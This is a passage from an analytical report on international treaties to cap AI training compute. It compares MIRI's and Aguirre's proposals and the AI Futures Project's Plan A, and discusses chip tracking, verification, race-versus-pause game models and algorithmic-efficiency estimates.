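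The expected delay is another reason. MIRI imagines the treaty taking effect one to two years after the draft and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years after the draft would match a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of drafting. That is more than the roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP used to train gpt-oss-120B, a near-frontier model that OpenAI released in 2025. A cap that looks far below the frontier might therefore allow models fairly close to the 2025 frontier.

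MIRI accepts that a low cap makes violations harder to detect. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. Lowering the cap therefore reduces what developers can gain by racing within the rules, but rivals will keep fearing violations unless they can detect them.

MIRI admits that even a cap of 10^24 FLOP is a gamble. One commenter on its explanation thinks that 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough for superintelligence, in which case no enforceable cap would prevent it. Another commenter expects resistance because the cap is much lower than the thresholds in existing laws. The EU imposes extra duties at 10^25 FLOP, and SB 53, a Californian law, sets its threshold at 10^26, so regulators who ask for a report at 10^26 FLOP will find it hard to explain a ban at 10^24.

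### Why MIRI would also ban research

A fixed cap weakens every year if training methods improve. If efficiency tripled each year, a 10^24 FLOP training run five years from now would match a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, which is more than the estimated training compute for Claude Opus 4. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary home computers could become dangerous. Scher and colleagues worry even more about sudden jumps in efficiency, which would give inspectors no warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold on its own. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute than today's methods.

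Their treaty therefore bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the other rules impossible to check. The ban covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across many small, scattered clusters, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or materials science, could continue.

In principle, this stops companies from competing by finding better methods, which a cap on training runs alone would still allow. It is also the hardest part of the treaty to verify. The draft relies on auditors placed inside high-risk organizations, interviews with researchers, and protection and asylum for whistleblowers. Monitoring seems manageable at the leading AI companies, which employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical. But Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of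 people with ordinary hardware could work on a new approach unnoticed. A government that suspects its rival of running such a group has a reason to start one too.

### What a race could still win

The estimated compute of existing models shows how differently the two caps would work:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Share of Aguirre's cap | Multiple of MIRI's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 0.3% | 3 |
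| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 0.5% | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2% | 21 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 6% | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 15% | 150 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 50% | 500 |

Aguirre set his cap only slightly above the compute used to train any model at the time. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, a developer would go from Grok 4's level to the cap in about five months. The data center that Lee described as the largest of 2025 could reach the cap in two and a half months. The leading laboratories don't publish their figures, so the current frontier may already be above the cap.

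Several companies could therefore reach Aguirre's cap quickly and keep racing on methods, data and experiments, most of which fall outside the cap. If AGI is possible with less than 10^27 FLOP, which Aguirre does not rule out, companies could still win the largest commercial prize he describes, and only the liability rules would restrain them. The cap might remove the prize that governments most fear a rival winning, a runaway superintelligence, provided that building one takes more than 10^27 FLOP.

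MIRI's cap would end competition through larger training runs. Companies could train new models with at most a five-hundredth of Grok 4's compute, and as long as the research ban held, those models could not come close to the ones companies already run. Companies would still compete on price, service and specialized products. They would also keep their existing models, so whoever owned the strongest one when the treaty started would keep the lead, and rivals would have no legal way to catch up. A company or government that saw the treaty coming would therefore have good reason to finish its largest run first. Scher and colleagues propose to introduce the treaty in stages, starting with transparency measures, which is politically easier but would leave more time for such a rush.

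Neither cap removes the gain from a breakout, an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone can intervene, because both drafts leave the chips intact. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with working data centers could move fast after leaving the treaty, whereas it might need a decade or more if everyone had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. Their treaty keeps the chips so that people can keep using current AI, and it allows the council to limit yearly production so that no country can stockpile them.

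### What each draft gives up

Aguirre believes the world would lose surprisingly little. He would put the effort into "Tool AI", meaning systems that do not combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence and that people can control. Many valuable systems need little compute. By his figures, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. That is roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, low enough to need no approval even under MIRI's treaty. For national security, he proposes a government program on the scale of the Apollo missions to build secure and trustworthy AI.

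Aguirre admits that cures for diseases and longer lives would take longer to arrive, and calls this a real drawback. He answers that humanity can wait until it knows how to build AGI safely, and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. This is less convincing for people who are already old or ill. If AGI would have brought the cures sooner, people will die because of the wait, so the case for waiting has to rest on how likely a disaster is.

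Scher and colleagues ask for a larger sacrifice. Under their treaty, the world would give up general models better than today's, perhaps for decades, and MIRI accepts that a cap set too low would waste a huge amount of value. The US would also lose its lead in AI. Inspections could expose commercial and military secrets, and the AI industry and financial markets would suffer. A government could misuse the powers to track chips and researchers, although Scher and colleagues think an uncontrolled race is worse in this respect, because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. Aguirre's cap does less, but readers who think the chance of extinction is far smaller will probably find it easier to justify.

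### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes the usual argument against a ban, that every state would be better off racing whatever its rivals did. It models two states that each choose to race or pause. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Aguirre is a co-author.

If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. A winner that paused always keeps control, while a winner that raced keeps it with probability s, which the authors set at 0.85. C has no upper limit, so a disaster here can be much worse than in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where it was at worst as bad as losing to a hated rival.

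A state also improves its odds by racing while its rival pauses, and how much depends on technological uncertainty, σ. If the two states are equally capable, the one that races raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent at σ = 0.1, but only to 68 percent at σ = 0.2.

Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. A state does best to pause alongside a pausing rival if

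C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

and to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

For two equally capable states, q is 0.5 and the formulas give these minimum values of C:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

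With the values in the top row, both states race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these values, as between Fudenberg and Koh's two cutoffs, racing and pausing are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. Aguirre's promise of assurance fits this middle range best, since each state would keep to a pause if it could be sure the other would too. A smaller winner's advantage or greater uncertainty lowers the level of harm at which pausing makes sense.

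The result changes when one state is ahead. Suppose σ is 0.1, W is 1 and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. Once C reaches about 1.4, the leader is willing to pause even if its rival races. The state behind joins a pause only when C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Between those values, the leader pauses and the other state keeps racing, which is what American opponents of a pause expect China to do.

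The model makes a moratorium look more attractive than it would be in practice. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so even when both pause, which here means developing carefully, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does it safely. With W = 1, two equal states that pause can each expect half the value of a safe win. A cap that lasts for decades offers them only the world as it is, and a government that values this at less than half a safe win would have to fear disaster more than the model suggests to stay in. The uncertainty in the formulas is also only about who wins, although the authors describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

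### Why governments might still refuse

The model depends on how bad governments think losing control would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take this danger seriously. They cite warnings from leading researchers, polls in which most Americans oppose building superintelligence until it is proven safe, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and President Biden's now-revoked executive order. This is good evidence that researchers and the public worry about losing control, but much weaker evidence of what the leaders of the US and China would give up to prevent it.

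A government that believed racing carried a 15 percent chance of human extinction would surely put C far above 8.9 and stop by itself. Neither government has stopped, so presumably both still consider the danger smaller or more remote than it is in the model. If the chance of losing control is lowered from 15 to 5 percent and the other values stay as in the top row, the value of C at which equal states would pause together rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

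The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that a moratorium by the US alone would give China an enormous advantage. It points to the head of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, who has announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence. Neither draft asks the US to stop alone for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Without enforcement elsewhere, an agreement between the two countries might last a couple of years before another competitor reached the frontier.

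Scher and colleagues also write that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and they expect this to change once leaders understand the danger. The treaty would give China an equal vote over a technology in which it is behind, which is a reason to sign that the US lacks. The US would be giving up a lead, though a short one by this estimate. Scher and colleagues foresee that even after signing, leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

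## Enforcing a cap through chips and data centers

A government that has signed a cap has less reason to cheat or leave if it can see that its rival is complying. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Nobody can count a rival's training operations from outside the data center, so inspectors would have to start with the chips that perform them. They would need to find the chips, monitor them, and learn whether they are being used to train new models or only to run existing ones.

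### Finding the chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so new ones are fairly easy to track. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, names Nvidia in the US and Huawei in China among the designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the US and SMIC in China among the manufacturers. Governments could order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and Alexander notes that some restrictions on buyers already exist. Governments could also place auditors in the factories, though joint American and Chinese audits would be new.

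Chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, compulsory reporting, power-use measurements, surprise inspections, whistleblower reports and intelligence gathering. Public sources alone would miss most of the hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists more than 500 large systems and estimates that they make up 10 to 20 percent of those in existence.

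Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new chips would not be enough, even though these will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would satisfy either side, because each would assume that the other was hiding something. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says that even an honest Chinese government could not prove its honesty if the country contained smuggled chips that it could not find.

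*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers. Such sites may be hard to detect, and many small ones can increasingly work together on one training run. Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can count them, install cameras and check that none leave. This work could begin immediately if governments gave inspectors access.

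A less intrusive method would locate each chip by timing its replies to servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would place the chip less than 1,500 kilometers from the server. But a chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer from the approved place. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

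### Checking what the chips do

A data center can account for its chips much as a company accounts for its money. The operator records what each chip did and when, and inspectors check the records. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a training run above the cap.

A lower cap requires more exact records. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. Each chip is capable of about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 50 percent utilization, a run at Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would take 556 million chip-hours, nearly two thirds of the year's total, which no operator could hide in its records. A run at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would take about 556,000, or 0.06 percent, so inspectors could verify 99.9 percent of the site's chip-hours and still miss it.

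*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how inspectors could check such records without reading them all. Taps on the site's network capture evidence of what the chips are doing, and the system commits the operator to those records before anyone knows which ones inspectors will examine. Inspectors then pick some at random and re-run the work on isolated computers to see whether the results match. If 1 percent of the records were false, checking 300 would turn up at least one false record about 95 percent of the time, but if only 0.06 percent were false, inspectors would have to check nearly 5,000 for the same chance of finding one. Both countries would also have to trust the computers used to re-run the work, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be difficult to arrange.

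Inspectors could also limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out mostly text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and only a slow link to the outside. Such a group could still serve customers but would contribute little to a larger training run. This limit needs only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any company's code. But 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP on their own in about six months, so a cap as low as MIRI's would require smaller groups or additional checks.

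A more ambitious design attaches a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip can connect to. An enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

Most of these checks are not ready:

| Task | Possible now, if inspectors have access | Still in development |
|---|---|---|
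| Find the chips | Sales records, factory audits, power use, intelligence work | Chips that report their own location |
| Keep them in place | Counting, cameras | Location reports that a state cannot fake |
| Tell training from ordinary use | Inspectors on site, interviews, whistleblowers | Network taps with re-running, limits on wiring, secure processors |

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in under two years. In July 2026, Alexander estimated that the monitoring technology was still one to two years away. The two estimates may not refer to the same devices, but they suggest that progress has been slow. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, a post by an advocate of such systems, reports that developers are working on pilots. Until the systems work, governments would have to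 accept foreign inspectors inside their data centers, and MIRI's treaty would begin with such inspections.

Even a complete system of this kind would leave some military uses unchecked. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons that use AI. Inspectors might therefore verify that an army had not trained a forbidden model but still not know how it used the permitted ones.

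### The sixteen-chip rule

MIRI's treaty would not put every chip under watch. It would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. With each chip capable of 10^15 FLOP/s and running at 50 percent utilization, they perform 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s between them. The time they would need to reach the cap is

10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds

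or about four years. In 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs twice as fast, they would need about two.

The rule protects the treaty's other limits less well. The same sixteen chips would take two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level above which developers need approval, and less than five months to reach the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training. Someone who downloaded a strong existing model could therefore improve it illegally on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring.

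Better methods would weaken the rule further unless the treaty's research ban held. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate MIRI cites, about five chips could do the work of today's sixteen after one year, and about two could do it after two years.

### Training across many small sites

The four-year figure also depends on the violator having only one site. A hundred sites of sixteen chips each would have 1,600 chips, and a government could afford many more. The table below uses MIRI's 2025 price and shows how long such a network would take to reach 10^24 FLOP, first with no loss from the distance between sites and then with slow connections wasting 90 percent of the computing power.

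| Sites | Chips | Cost of chips | No loss | 90 percent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | $500,000 | 4 years | Does not apply |
| 10 | 160 | $5 million | 5 months | 4 years |
| 100 | 1,600 | $50 million | 2 weeks | 5 months |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | $500 million | 35 hours | 2 weeks |

In ordinary training, chips exchange corrections to the model after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy for many steps before the sites combine their results and continue, so they send each other far less data. Researchers have trained language models this way over ordinary internet connections, though with much less compute than frontier models use. The efficiency lost by training across distant sites thus seems to be shrinking, but public experiments don't show how large the loss would be in a secret run near the cap.

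Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring even relatively small data centers. They expect legal training runs to stay in a few large sites, but a ban would give violators a reason to spread theirs out. Training methods that send less data would also make limits on wiring less effective.

A violator who spreads chips across many sites still has to obtain them without leaving a trail in the sales records, and every extra site needs staff who might report the violation. Inspectors might never notice one small cluster, so the 16-chip rule depends heavily on chip tracking, which could lead them to investigate a buyer whose 1,600 chips went to a hundred addresses.

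### Plan A

Inspectors will probably miss some chips, so it matters how much anyone could gain by using them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a deal called Plan A under which a secret project would gain little. In this scenario, the US and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* recommends the plan but does not predict it, and puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

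Under Plan A, the two countries would limit how capable AI systems may be, rather than set a hard cap on training compute. They would raise the limit together while the total amount of compute kept growing, then pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts. The deal would rely on much the same enforcement as a compute cap, with each country declaring its data centers and letting the other inspect them.

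Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99 percent of the compute useful for AI progress would be in large data centers that countries could declare. Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, says the team estimates that 98.5 percent of existing chips could be traced. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. If these figures are roughly right, money is a minor obstacle compared with persuading the two governments.

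Companies would also have to publish their AI research, including their training methods and what they run in their research data centers. Work for customers would stay private. A company that found a better method could not keep it to itself, so it would gain little by finding it first, as in Gan's model.

Publishing the logs should also expose violations sooner. If auditors visited once a month, a violation could go undetected for up to a month. Auditors might also mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research. Rival companies could check open logs every day, and they have the expertise to recognize a violation and a reason to report it.

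### What a secret project could win

The AI Futures Project considered a case in which the Chinese government hides smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station. According to Alexander, the team estimates that a project using the untraced 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. However, *Additional research for Plan A* reports different intuitions about covert projects and substantial remaining uncertainty.

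Even a small share of the world's chips can provide a lot of computing power. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach MIRI's cap in under six hours and Aguirre's in less than eight months. Plan A tolerates such a cluster because the open projects would have far more compute and stay ahead of it. Kokotajlo argues that if the hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the open projects could do so in a few months, so anyone who fears the cluster should fear the present race even more. This is a good reply to people who would rather race than trust inspectors, but it does not show that inspectors could enforce a cap. If superintelligence needs little compute, the cap may fail even though racing is also dangerous.

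The same comparison explains why Kokotajlo does not want open projects to stop. If they did, a secret project would gain on them every year and might eventually pass them. Governments could instead raise the ceiling just fast enough for the open projects to stay ahead. They could not raise it much faster, since the secret project would probably copy many of the open projects' discoveries. Publishing all research reduces the prize for open companies, but it also helps a violator by making copying easier.

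The AI Futures Project has run about a hundred role-playing exercises on how an AI race might unfold. In perhaps four of them, countries shut down most data centers while the US, China or both secretly continued with a small number of smuggled chips. Those exercises ran out of time before anyone learned who would win. The players' choices are weak evidence of what real governments would do, but they suggest that a deal would not end the temptation to cheat.

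### The overhang

A government that openly breaks a cap has far more computing power than a secret project, because it can use all its declared data centers. Chips and training methods keep improving under a cap, so the overhang, which is the capability a government could quickly gain by breaking the cap, grows every year.

Tom Davidson makes this objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. In Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. So if the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times (5^2) as fast as without the deal, and if it failed in 2040, 625 times (5^4) as fast. A process that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and fourteen hours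 in 2040. The fivefold estimate is speculative and may not hold through four successive tenfold increases.

Small leads would then matter much more. If two weeks brought as much progress as a year does now, a two-week lead could be as decisive as a year's lead today. A country that suspected its rival of preparing to break out would have a strong reason to go first. Davidson adds that a violator could start using all the published algorithms the deal had forbidden. More companies and countries could do this, because Plan A helps those behind to catch up. China in particular would be much closer to the US in compute and methods than it is now.

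How much the overhang matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up can hardly make things worse. But if the risk is only 10 percent because a shortage of compute would keep progress gradual, a deal that builds up compute could create a new danger.

The objection also applies to a hard cap on training runs. Companies under such a cap could keep buying chips to serve their customers and later use them for training. MIRI's treaty leaves existing data centers in place, but Scher and colleagues are optimistic that good verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty would stop a state that tried to break out.

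### Destroying the new compute

The AI Futures Project would rather ensure that neither side keeps its new compute if the deal collapses. New chips would need regular coded permission from the rival country to keep working. New data centers would be in third countries within the rival's reach, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could disable or seize the other's new hardware, leaving both with roughly the compute they had before the deal. Kokotajlo hopes this would be less likely to start a war than missile strikes on data centers near Washington.

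Davidson doubts that the destruction would come in time. If detection took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over. The violator might also have disabled the shutdown codes or sent troops to defend its sites.

His greatest worry is that if one country broke the deal, the other would choose not to act. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a country from attacking, but under Plan A it would protect the violator. If the US broke the deal and China destroyed the new American data centers, China would expect to lose its own.

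China would also fall further behind. In the scenario, it has 20 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and the US has 35 percent. Each country also keeps older chips in storage, outside the other's reach, split 80 to 8 in favor of the US. If only these survived, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. China would also have to destroy the violator's chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, and expect the same in return. By then, chip factories and robots would make up most of both economies.

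Kokotajlo agrees that destroying compute would be enormously costly and thinks that it should be, so that nobody threatens it in a trade dispute. Countries would respond to lesser violations with tariffs and other ordinary pressure, and would destroy compute only to prevent something worse, such as a rival's complete domination. He concedes that governments might wrongly judge a dangerous project to be safe and let it continue. He still thinks this would be better than the present race, because it would come after several years of slower, more open development.

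That answer covers a government that misjudges the danger, but the threat also has to deter a government that is deciding whether to break the deal. It does little if that government believes its rival would hesitate. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centers without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but no person could then step in to stop a false alarm.

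### Letting the cap rise, or stopping the chips

A cap that rises on a schedule leaves less overhang than a fixed cap because developers can use some of the new compute. Suppose the stock of chips grows fivefold a year, as it does in Plan A from 2030 to 2033. Under a fixed cap, the ratio of the largest possible training run to the cap would grow 125-fold in three years. If the cap doubled each year, the ratio would grow about 16-fold. To keep the ratio constant, the cap would have to rise as fast as the stock, and it would then restrain developers very little.

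Countries could also slow the growth of the stock of compute. In Plan A, compute grows by only about 25 to 100 percent a year from 2034, and countries use tradable permits to limit growth to one doubling a year. A cap that doubled every year would then rise at least as fast as the stock.

A schedule also has drawbacks. If companies knew when the cap would rise, each could prepare to be the first to reach the new level, so every increase might start a short race. A schedule fixed years ahead would also raise the cap even if safety research had fallen behind. Under Plan A, the US and China would have to agree on each increase, which avoids this problem but gives them regular occasions to quarrel.

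Davidson would start by stopping the growth of compute. Governments would ban new data centers and chip factories, and AI would improve slowly through better software. If the deal failed, each side would need time to build more hardware. Governments could also permit more chips later if software turned out to be the more dangerous route, but they would be very reluctant to destroy existing data centers.

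Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was a reasonable alternative. He prefers to let compute grow because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and because safety methods that work on current designs might fail on new ones. Extra compute would also let developers choose safer but less efficient systems. If a safe design needed ten times as much compute, a year or two of growth could supply it, whereas without new chips, using that design would make the work ten times slower.

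Letting compute grow reduces the gain from a secret project, because open projects can stay ahead of it, but gives a country more to gain by openly breaking the deal. Freezing compute reduces that second gain, but progress then comes from software, which is easier than chips for a secret project to steal.

Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies before it seeks a deal with China. He suggests requiring them to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and 20 percent for research and training, down from what he guesses is about half today. Inspectors would only have to tell the two kinds of work apart. He estimates that the rule would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent, though a similar cut in Gan's model delayed the companies by only a few months. The rule would also create an overhang, since companies could shift compute from serving customers back to research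 as soon as the rule lapsed.

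## Algorithmic efficiency: 36 innovations measured against a cap

Even a perfectly enforced cap weakens if developers keep learning to get the same capability from less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this with a graph of capability against training compute. More compute moves a developer up a sloping line, and a better method shifts the whole line to the left. If a new method is four times as efficient, a run of 10^24 FLOP produces a model that would previously have taken 4 × 10^24. Researchers call the second figure the run's effective compute, and a cap on training compute doesn't limit it.

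Better methods include better training data, model designs and training procedures. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this pair that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

### How fast the requirement falls

The best-known estimate, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each piece of training text counts for more every year. Compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so the two growth rates add. For example, if the value of a parameter doubled every 24 months and the value of a piece of text every 12, effective compute would double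 every 8 months. They found a doubling time of roughly 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14. The estimate covers only pre-training and assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports a criticism by Parker Whitfill that, because of this assumption, the estimated growth could be as much as nine times faster than the true growth.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and relate it to training compute, F:

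C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta trained each family with the same methods at different sizes. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a factor of about 6. But the estimate of k uses only twelve models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4, using only the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, and the full range is from 1 to 50.

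*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives much higher figures. Scher, who is first author on MIRI's draft treaty, measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and almost 60-fold in a weighted average. Individual lines range from twofold to about 30,000-fold, so the method is fragile. Scher himself expects a 20-fold annual fall, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

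One commenter on the post objected that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and that reasoning models replace some training compute with extra computation when they answer. But the commenter's forecast for the following year implied a thirteenfold fall, so the commenter disagreed with the post less than it seemed.

Catching up is faster than advancing the frontier partly because of distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its larger teacher's abilities and took 3 percent of the compute. Distillation helps a developer match an existing model, but it doesn't produce abilities that the teacher lacks. Scher's figures are therefore the better guide to how soon a small run could match one of today's best models, while the lower estimates are more useful for judging how soon a capped run could go beyond them.

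### What this does to a fixed cap

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP will match a 10^27 run with today's methods after 3 ÷ log10(g) years. The most powerful model allowed under MIRI's cap would then be as capable as the most powerful one Aguirre's cap would allow today. To prevent this, governments would have to divide the cap by g every year. The table shows the required cuts and how long a single H100, at 50 percent utilization, would need to reach the cap after five years of cuts.

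| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10^24 matches 10^27 | Yearly cut needed | Cap after five years (FLOP) | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 67% | 4 × 10^21 | 95 days |
| 6-fold | 3.9 | 83% | 1.3 × 10^20 | 3 days |
| 16-fold | 2.5 | 94% | 9.5 × 10^17 | 32 minutes |

At 60-fold a year, the match would take 1.7 years. Rates this high probably can't last, because they depend on copying from stronger models and a cap would stop developers from training new ones. The last row of the table is best read as a warning against extrapolating the catch-up rate for five years. Even at threefold a year, though, inspectors would eventually be looking for individual chips.

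A yearly review, as in Miotti's treaty, would also leave the cap too loose for most of the year if progress were fast. To keep the cap's effect constant, governments would have to lower it by about 9 percent a month at the threefold rate and 21 percent at the sixteenfold rate. Since nobody knows the true rate, they could easily choose the wrong schedule. If they lowered the cap threefold a year while methods improved sixfold, the effective compute of the largest legal run would double every year and be 32 times as large after five. If they lowered it faster than methods improved, they would ban models they had meant to allow.

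### Barnett's test

A cap would weaken more slowly if it also held back research into better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) looks at how much compute such research has taken. Barnett, who works at MIRI, lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Both models were among the best open models when they came out, and their developers described the training in detail.

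For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used by every model trained for the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. He also estimated the combined speed of the chips. The transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. For nine of the innovations, the training compute was negligible. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to show that they worked. Some of these nine still needed many chips. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

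Barnett then asks which of the 36 innovations would have fit under a cap. He considers limits on a researcher's total operations over a period and limits on the speed of the hardware a researcher may own. Limiting operations to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would limiting hardware to eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

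All 36 innovations on his list would have fit under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. The one that used the most compute, a method of training models to predict several words at once, took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP. Twenty-four took less than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a training run would need approval under MIRI's treaty. These totals cover whole research projects, so the individual runs were smaller still. Without its separate ban on research, the treaty would not have stopped any of this work outright.

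However, the innovations that needed less compute tend to be older. Eighteen of the 36 took less than 10^21 FLOP, but none of the eight from 2024 did. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels may slow progress.

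Several limits of the study make research appear to need less compute than it does. Barnett counts only what successful papers report, which excludes failed experiments and many of the later, larger tests that showed an innovation still worked at scale. The leading American companies keep many of their methods secret, and these may have taken far more compute to develop. He also leaves out post-training, which may have different compute requirements.

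Scarcity would have the opposite effect, because researchers with a fixed compute allowance would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for ideas that need less compute. Barnett cannot measure this effect, because the leading laboratories had plenty of compute in the years he studied.

He also gives each innovation equal weight. A cap that allowed half the innovations might have allowed most of the benefit or very little of it, depending on which ones mattered. The transformer would have fit easily under both of his example caps. The work on the Chinchilla scaling laws, which established how to balance a model's size against its data, took about 10^23 FLOP and would have exceeded the cap set at GPT-2's compute.

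### Whether better methods depend on larger runs

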